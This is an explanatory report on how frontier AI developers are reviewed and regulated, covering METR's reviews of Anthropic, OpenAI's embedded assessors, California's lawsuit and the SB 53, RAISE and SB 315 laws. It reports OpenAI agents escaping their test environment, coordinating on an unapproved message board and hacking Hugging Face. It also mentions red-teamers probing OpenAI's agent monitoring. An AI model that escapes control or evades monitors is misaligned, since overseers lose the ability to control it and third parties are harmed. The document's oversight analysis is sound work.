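Anthropic has obtained reviews more often than its policy requires. METR lists five reviews of the company's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, and some were blunt. In May 2026 METR (2026) concluded that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, the framing of its questions, and the trouble people have giving well-calibrated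 answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

METR's criticism is good evidence that a reviewer the company invites can be candid. But the policy does not require Anthropic to answer a critical review or to reconsider a decision because of one.

Anthropic has also kept more control over some reviews than its policy would allow over a mandatory one. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, called their review "relatively lightweight", and disclosed that the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic did not use the veto, and METR changed none of its conclusions. A veto still makes a series of favourable reviews less reassuring, because the company could have blocked unfavourable ones. METR expected different terms in future.

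About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. The auditor looks at "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it could find that Anthropic published a report late or failed to send it to the board, but not that the report reached the wrong conclusion. Anthropic does not promise to publish the audit, and its rules on the independence of reviewers do not expressly cover the auditor. The audit still has some value, because breaches of procedure are the easiest for an outsider to establish.

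### METR's work inside Anthropic

METR had much better access for its study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

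On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The company is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that evaluators can study commercially sensitive or dangerous information and give the public their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially.

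METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

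When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. The Associated Press article *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) led with the simple claim that Anthropic was working about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

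METR's estimates range from well below to well above the doubling in Anthropic's threshold for automated research. After eleven weeks inside the company, METR could not determine whether Anthropic had crossed that threshold. Better access might not have helped, because both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to interpret the evidence they had.

METR also suggested that the public version of Anthropic's August Risk Report would have been more informative if it had described the acceleration from AI as "roughly two" rather than "less than two". As Brinsa recounts, METR had calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied acceleration by a factor of 1.97. The threshold depends on the size of the acceleration, and only a reviewer with the private text could have made this criticism.

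Because of Anthropic's redactions, the public has to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. The agreement did let METR disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material, so readers know roughly how much they cannot check. But METR could only publish its findings, whereas in *Al-Nashif* the European Court expected the independent body to be able to overrule the government.

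Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. METR may have influenced the announcement, though the company did not say that the report had changed its mind.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI used to give evaluators much less. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol through the same kind of remote connection that customers use, but with some extra access, including to the model's raw written reasoning and to a version without its usual restrictions. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its account of the testing.

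On 12 September, after the Hugging Face break-in and a similar pledge by Anthropic, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later OpenAI published the priorities and principles it wanted assessors to follow. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one principle would give the company time to fix problems before assessors published them. Software security researchers also delay publication in this way, which makes sense if publishing would help an attacker but less sense if the finding is that the company broke its own rules.

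OpenAI announced the first agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of the four assessors described their terms in some detail, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | Subject | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
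| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the quality of its monitoring | METR sets priorities within the agreed run; monitoring study only preliminarily agreed |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; unpaid |

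Transluce will be able to study several models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with transcripts and safety documents. It can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to agree. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends, screening them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. In a dispute over access or redactions, Transluce goes first to its contact at the company, then to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly if necessary. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

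OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information from its report. Apollo's agreement gives it more protection against redactions, since OpenAI may not request one simply because a finding is unfavourable. Both organisations can explain how redactions have affected their conclusions.

Two other rules could keep important findings from the public. Under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that her team routinely ignored alarms, and the records did not show this, OpenAI could keep her account out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could then disclose only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions. The rule guards against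 gossip and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company control over employees' testimony about it.

Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction, since experimental models carried out the attack on Hugging Face. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the full findings, so at least some people outside management will see them.

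Critics said these terms fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. Von Arx thinks free conversation matters because employees can point out what an assessor has missed.

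OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and plans a broader assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because the partners are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to choose them, but he thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge. He particularly doubts Goodfire's role, which looks to him more like contract work. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

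Reviewers with narrow access can still find problems. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and had found several new weaknesses. The two reviewers had a well-defined task, and success was easy to recognise.

Most questions about catastrophic risk are harder to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk of "auditing" and "verifying" before the science can support it. Companies seldom make structured safety claims that could be shown to be true or false, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to escape human control. Good test scores may only mean that a model has learned to pass the tests. An assessor in this position gives a useful expert opinion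 on whether a risk is acceptable, which is different from an auditor's finding that a company broke a rule. Competent assessors are likely to disagree.

### Trustees, directors and staff

Trustees and directors, unlike evaluators, can block a company's actions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can refuse to approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on comparisons with competitors. When Anthropic created the Trust in 2023, it also gave the trustees power to elect a growing share of the company's directors. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until the company has addressed safety concerns, a power OpenAI announced in 2024.

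Trustees and directors are less well placed to find out what is happening. Management writes most of what they read and briefs them on it. Anthropic commits to brief the Trust regularly on its models, tests and safeguards, but does not promise the trustees a right to interview staff or search the company's records. Directors also owe duties to the company, which may make them slow to block a profitable release to protect people outside it. Outside assessors can help, and OpenAI's decision to give its committee Transluce's unredacted findings may matter more than the public report.

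Employees have excellent access but little independence. Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously, and promises to investigate and record the reports and to protect staff from retaliation. It must promptly tell the board about any confirmed report that involves a material safety risk, but it only "may" tell the public. It also promises that agreements with employees will not stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. This promise protects outsiders most directly, because employees can go to the press or a regulator if the internal channel fails.

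Unlike review by a court, all these channels depend on the company's continued consent. Anthropic's board can amend the policy after consulting the Trust, and OpenAI can decline to renew an assessor's pilot.

### How a published promise becomes a legal claim

Courts do not ordinarily review a private company's decisions as they would a ministry's, though they have sometimes reviewed private bodies that regulate others. A member of the public usually cannot sue for breach of contract over a safety framework either, because the company has made no contract with them. Under general law, the frameworks are open to challenge mainly on the ground that they contain false statements.

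In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "deceptive" business practices, meaning statements or omissions likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The closest precedent for AI safety frameworks is the FTC's treatment of privacy policies. From the late 1990s, it treated companies that broke their own published policies as having deceived their customers, even where no law had required a policy. The first case often ends in an order, and violating that order can be very expensive. Facebook accepted an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated the order.

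California's Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and can apply to a company's claims about its conduct as well as to its product advertisements. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), a Californian sued over press releases and letters in which Nike had defended the working conditions at its suppliers' factories. The state's Supreme Court held that these statements were commercial speech, so the laws against false advertising and unfair competition could apply to any that were false. The parties settled before trial. A company's account of how safely it trains its models looks similar, at least where the company is trying to attract customers.

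Investors have their own claims under federal securities law, under which a company may be liable for a material misstatement that caused them a loss. The rules depend on where the statement appeared and are strictest for the documents a company uses when it first sells shares to the public.

A company accused of breaking its framework can argue, among other defences, that its words were too vague to be false. After Hewlett-Packard's chief executive resigned in 2010 for violating the company's standards of conduct, shareholders sued because the company had promoted those standards. A federal appeals court in California rejected the claim in 2017 because it considered a code of ethics aspirational, not a guarantee that everyone followed it. A safety framework full of words like "aim" and "strive" would be open to the same argument.

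The company can also argue that its statement was an opinion. Many decisions under the frameworks are opinions, including OpenAI's "holistic judgment" that a model has crossed a threshold. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a share prospectus is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong. But such an opinion can mislead investors if the company omits facts about its basis that conflict with what a reasonable reader would assume. This rule would be important if a company told investors that a threshold was some way off while its own analysts thought it might have been crossed.

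A promise about the future is harder to challenge as deceptive than a description of the present. "We monitor all training runs" is false if the company does not monitor them, but "We will halt development" is usually deceptive only if the company did not intend to do so when it wrote the promise. So a company that honestly changes its mind, and amends its framework before acting, will often have deceived nobody.

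Since 2004, private claimants under California's Unfair Competition Law must also show that they lost money or property and, in a deception case, normally that they relied on the statement. Few customers choose a chatbot because of its developer's capability thresholds, and the people most exposed to a catastrophe may not be customers. Public authorities do not have to show loss or reliance, which is why the most important case so far comes from an attorney general.

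### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, the day OpenAI announced its embedded assessors, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in San Francisco over the attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code that lets public authorities act against a public nuisance, which is broadly a condition that unreasonably interferes with the community's rights.

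Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face got in touch days later. According to the complaint, OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped from the test environment. The company has since told the attorney general's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

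The attorney general calls misleading OpenAI's public assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. He also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient. If he can prove this, the internal policies would show that OpenAI knew what care required, and the public statements that it claimed to be taking that care.

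The exact wording of OpenAI's assurances will matter for the deception claim, which requires a misleading statement. The attorney general can argue public nuisance whatever OpenAI said, on the ground that the testing endangered the public. OpenAI might reply that it has since corrected the dangerous conditions. The attorney general argues that the threat continues, citing similar incidents that OpenAI and others have identified since the attack, including intrusions into foreign government databases and an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company's own systems.

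*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reported that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. The complaint also seeks civil penalties, which can reach $2,500 per violation under the Unfair Competition Law. For a company of OpenAI's size, the order would probably matter more than the penalties. A judge could turn a vague assurance about monitoring into a specific duty that OpenAI could not remove by amending its framework.

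OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, answered that the state appeared to be singling the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack, its stronger safeguards, and a framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions, and said the company would keep working with the attorney general. Other companies' incidents support his claim that the problem is shared, but that would be a weak defence if OpenAI had told the public it had the problem under control.

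The case also shows that access depends heavily on legal power. The California Attorney General complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI may dispute this, but a judge can decide what it has to hand over and punish a refusal, whereas Transluce can only report that OpenAI refused.

Lawsuits are slow. California sued four months after the attack, and a judgment may be years away. A court could in principle issue an urgent order before a release, but the plaintiff would have to convince it of a legal wrong and an imminent danger, using technical evidence that METR's own experts are unsure about.

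### The FTC and Anthropic's investors

The FTC is also starting to use its existing powers. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported in October that the agency was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law and had reportedly asked for documents about incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The investigation does not itself establish that either company deceived anyone. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

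Anthropic has been exposed to claims from public shareholders since it sold shares on 19 November. It announced that it had met the threshold for automated research in an amended registration statement, which a company files before such a sale. If a registration statement contains a material misstatement, buyers of the shares can generally sue the company without proving that it meant to mislead them. Congress has given companies some protection for forecasts, but not for those made in initial public offerings. Anthropic's finding rested on expectations about future models, so in a dispute the company would probably rely on *Omnicare* and on the warnings elsewhere in the document.

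This gives Anthropic a strong reason to describe its thresholds carefully. But securities law protects people who lose money on shares. A company could tell investors that its models might cause a catastrophe and still comply fully with it, and any damages for a misstatement would go to shareholders.

### Does the law reward vague promises?

Unfortunately, under these rules, the more precisely a company describes what it will do, the easier it is to prove that it did something else. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework over GPT-5.3-Codex because the framework contained a definite requirement. Had OpenAI written that it would consider safeguards "as appropriate", the group would have had no basis for the accusation. A cautious lawyer might therefore conclude that having no framework is safest, and advise a company that has one to replace "will" with "may". The court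 in the Hewlett-Packard case gave lawyers a reason to recommend that change.

It is hard to tell how much the risk of lawsuits explains the wording of current frameworks. Anthropic describes the aims in its safety roadmap as public goals and "not hard commitments", which reduces its legal exposure. But it also says it wants goals ambitious enough to push the company, so it might have chosen the same words even if nobody could sue. Competition and uncertain science also encourage vague wording.

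The incentive has limits. Vague promises do not protect a company from claims of public nuisance or negligence, because those claims concern what the company did. Precision can even help in court, since records showing that a company followed its own clear rule are good evidence that it took care. Customers and potential recruits may also prefer a company that commits itself. But these benefits are less certain than the legal risk, and they do little for a company that expects to want an exception.

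If the law requires every large developer to publish a framework, companies can no longer avoid legal risk by publishing nothing. But penalties for breaking a framework could encourage companies to promise less if each one remains free to decide what to promise, because a company with demanding rules would risk fines for conduct that a company with empty rules could repeat without penalty. To remove that incentive, a statute also has to set some minimum content, such as measurable thresholds and a stated response when a model reaches them. A framework too vague to meet the minimum would then violate the law. The statute could also protect companies that depart from their own stricter rules in good faith and promptly disclose why, so that a company could promise more than the minimum without exposing itself to an easy lawsuit.

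## State laws that require developers to follow their own frameworks

California's SB 53 makes it illegal for a large AI developer to violate its own safety framework. But the statute sets few requirements for how strict the framework must be, so the state enforces rules that each company writes for itself and may change. New York and Illinois have since passed laws with the same basic design.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. It was the first state statute specifically about the safety and transparency of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier written a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

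### What SB 53 requires of a framework

The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train a leading model without having to publish a framework.

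A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. It does not list AI that automates AI research, for which Anthropic's voluntary policy has a threshold.

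The framework has to address ten subjects, including the company's capability thresholds, the safeguards it applies, its review of both before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, its use of outside assessors, the security of model weights, and its response to incidents. The company only has to describe how it "approaches" each subject. A company that said it hires outside assessors whenever it finds them useful would have described its approach, even if it never hired any. The statute does not set the level of any threshold or require a company to hold back a model that reaches one.

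Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. After a material change, a developer has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, but the statute doesn't define an adequate justification. It also leaves unclear which version binds the developer in the meantime. If a developer loosens a rule on 1 March, releases a model on 10 March and publishes the change on 30 March, the state's attorney general could argue that the release had to comply with the version public on 10 March. The developer could reply that the 30-day period makes little sense unless a change can take effect before publication.

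### Disclosure, incidents and penalties

When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of the catastrophic risk assessments it made under its framework, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

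Companies may redact published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the original for five years. An investigator could therefore still obtain the redacted material long after a release.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. Large developers may not mislead the public about their compliance with their frameworks either. The ban applies to blog posts and voluntary policies as well as legally required documents, and a company cannot escape it by amending its framework. But it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which will protect many honest mistakes about uncertain science.

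Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public cannot obtain these reports under the state's public records law. From January 2027, the office will produce an annual summary without company names.

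SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An employer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain managers that the company has violated the law or poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The rules do not mention reports to journalists.

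The San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* criticised SB 53's protections for leaving out thousands of junior and mid-level staff, along with freelancers, temporary workers and board members. The gap is smaller than this suggests for ordinary employees, because SB 53 preserves their right to report violations under California's general whistleblower law, but it offers freelancers nothing comparable. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators removed contractors from the bill in the same amendments that cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

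Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined for breaking its framework, failing to publish or send a required document, failing to report an incident, or making a forbidden statement. The amount depends on the severity of the violation. Only companies with annual revenue above $500 million qualify as large, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. Only the attorney general can sue for the fine, although employees can sue over retaliation. SB 53 doesn't provide for a court order to stop a release.

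### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's legislature passed the first version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and no company could have weakened the rule by rewriting its own policy. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment removed the ban and lowered the maximum fines. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York’s AI safety and transparency bill* lists the original maximums as $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. They are now $1 million and $3 million.

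Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports. The table compares California's text with the amended texts of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
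|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Framework's content | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten | Same as California |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a finding or reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
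| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York requires detail, so officials have grounds to reject a framework that devotes one vague sentence to thresholds. The state's act also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to carry it out. The office can write regulations and may add reporting and publication requirements, so it could tighten the rules without new legislation. New York and Illinois both require large developers to file a statement identifying their owners and contacts, and to help pay for administration.

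The largest difference is that Illinois requires an annual audit. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as part of a shift away from relying on companies' own reports. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make the fee depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without taking notes.

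The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with the act, which includes following its own framework, and describes any material deviation. The company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. State officials also receive the redacted copy. The act gives them no express right to the full report, although the attorney general may be able to subpoena it. An auditor can thus establish that a developer ignored its threshold for biological weapons, but the act doesn't require anyone to assess whether that threshold was sensible.

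Where these laws apply may not matter much for most of the industry. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have set a de facto national standard, since developers will offer their models in all three. If so, Illinois's audits would give the whole country information about the largest companies.

### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year (Nolan and Forlini, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Fortune, 2026). The dispute was about whether OpenAI had carried out a step that its framework describes. The group had made a similar complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex in February, but that one was about the meaning of an ambiguous row in a table.

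OpenAI's legally required Frontier Governance Framework provides for assessing each new model in four risk categories and assigning it a tier from one to three. Fortune found no such tiers in OpenAI's publications on the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or Astra in September. OpenAI had instead evaluated the models under its voluntary Preparedness Framework. That framework has no category for loss of control, a danger OpenAI's agents had just demonstrated by breaking into Hugging Face.

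OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it shares its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It also repeated its earlier explanation of how its two frameworks relate.

The allegation is weak for harmful manipulation because OpenAI's framework defines no tiers for it. For cyberattacks, a reader can infer the missing answer because OpenAI rated Astra Critical and uses the same description for its highest legal tier. Loss of control is harder to explain because the voluntary framework contains no rating to convert to a legal tier.

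Even if OpenAI assigned the tiers privately and never promised to publish them, SB 53 separately requires companies to publish a summary of the assessments they make under their frameworks, and the results. OpenAI should therefore have summarised any such assessments it made. If it made none, it seems to have departed from its framework. Its best defence is probably that its tests under the voluntary framework also served as the assessments under the legal one. OpenAI did publish tests of whether Astra would evade monitoring or attack surrounding systems, which are relevant to loss of control even without a tier.

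A court would now decide whether that is enough, and it could overrule OpenAI. In February, when the only text was a voluntary policy, OpenAI decided what it meant. The company's statement that it complies is now also subject to the ban on misleading statements. OpenAI could still delete the tiers from its framework and publish a justification, but this would not excuse releases it had already made.

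The Midas Project cannot take the question to court itself and can only hope that the attorney general will. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune that it is "totally up to" companies "to choose what the rules are", as long as they then follow them.

### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack

California concluded that the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported this in September. The gap is in the statute's definition of a critical safety incident, which has four parts:

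- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

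The attack was plainly a loss of control, but nobody is known to have been hurt, and it caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The entry on deception is the only one that does not require harm. One could argue that it applied, because the agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not approved, and the test they were taking was meant to measure hacking, not deception. Anyone arguing this would have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI itself, rather than just slipped past weak controls, and that the episode made a catastrophe materially more likely.

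Legislators left this gap partly on purpose. According to the Assembly's analysis of late amendments to SB 53, they limited certain categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. This keeps trivial malfunctions out of reports to the state, but it also excludes near misses, which are the most useful warnings of a rare disaster. Aviation regulators collect reports of near collisions because they provide this kind of warning.

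Wiener now says Newsom should have signed the original bill. SB 1047 would have required reports within 72 hours of incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including cases where a model acted on its own without a user's request. That wording fits the Hugging Face attack much better. Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

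SB 53's update process doesn't cover this problem. Each year, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It doesn't have to review the definition of a critical safety incident, and any change would need a new law. New York and Illinois copied that four-part definition, so their 72-hour deadlines would not have applied to the attack either. New York's office might be able to issue a regulation requiring reports of near misses.

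SB 53 applied to the attack in part. A framework must address the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model will circumvent oversight, and OpenAI must follow what its framework says about those risks. It also may not mislead the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. These duties could support a penalty after an investigation, but they would not have alerted the state to the attack.

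In September, state legislators Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois called the agents' behaviour a "warning shot". According to Capitol Releases, they asked the leading laboratories to negotiate a shared framework for pacing AI development. They could only ask, because none of the three state laws lets an official slow a company down.

### Can the state verify compliance?

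Soon after SB 53 passed, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that the law contains no systematic way to check whether companies comply. The advocacy group predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Midas Project's allegation fits this prediction well, since the small non-profit noticed the missing tiers by comparing public documents. It could not have noticed a breach that left no public trace, such as a skipped internal security review.

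*Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), takes a more favourable view. It presents SB 53 as a response to a dilemma. If legislators act too early, they may entrench bad rules, and if they wait, they may leave society exposed to serious risks. The statute therefore leaves risk management to the companies, which have most of the expertise, and makes them disclose evidence that can inform later laws. Government bodies are supposed to verify the companies' claims.

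This explains why a legislature might sensibly decline to fix thresholds in 2025. But SB 53 relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they do. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries and incident reports but has no power to inspect a company or run its own tests. The Carnegie paper calls the law a critical first step and concludes that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

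They also identify decisions California still has to make to implement the law, including which companies it should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. If officials accept brief frameworks in the first years, companies will probably treat those as the standard. Some of the study's contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in these choices. One works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

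On 9 September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors by January 2029. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that unregistered auditors may not perform audits covered by the law after that date. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because it feared a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing.

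Even if California certifies auditors, SB 53 still doesn't require large developers to hire one. Verification can also be expensive. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reported that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of access to AI models, which OpenAI provided free. A state that wants to verify a company's claims without its help will need to budget for this.

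### Enforcement and challenges to the laws

California Attorney General Bonta does not appear to have brought a case under SB 53 by early December 2026. He opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September. His office's announcement of the subpoena, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), added that his department was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws. The caption of his November complaint against OpenAI cites only general law. A breach of SB 53 could still help his case, because the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful practices. That law also allows a judge to order changes, which SB 53 does not, and this may be one reason he chose it.

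No court appears to have ruled on whether any of the three statutes is constitutional. A company could object that the statutes force it to speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A developer might argue that its views on catastrophic risk are as contestable as a platform's views on hate speech. California could answer that a framework describes the safety procedures for a company's own product, so it is more like an ordinary commercial disclosure.

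Another possible objection is that one state is regulating the whole country. The Supreme Court made that objection harder to argue in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states.

Federal pre-emption, in which federal law displaces state law, is probably the greater threat. As IAPP noted, New York acted despite a White House order that sought to weaken state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Congress can override one, but it does not appear to have done so for these laws. In late September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies met President Trump and endorsed a federal approach that favours self-regulation, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next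 Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

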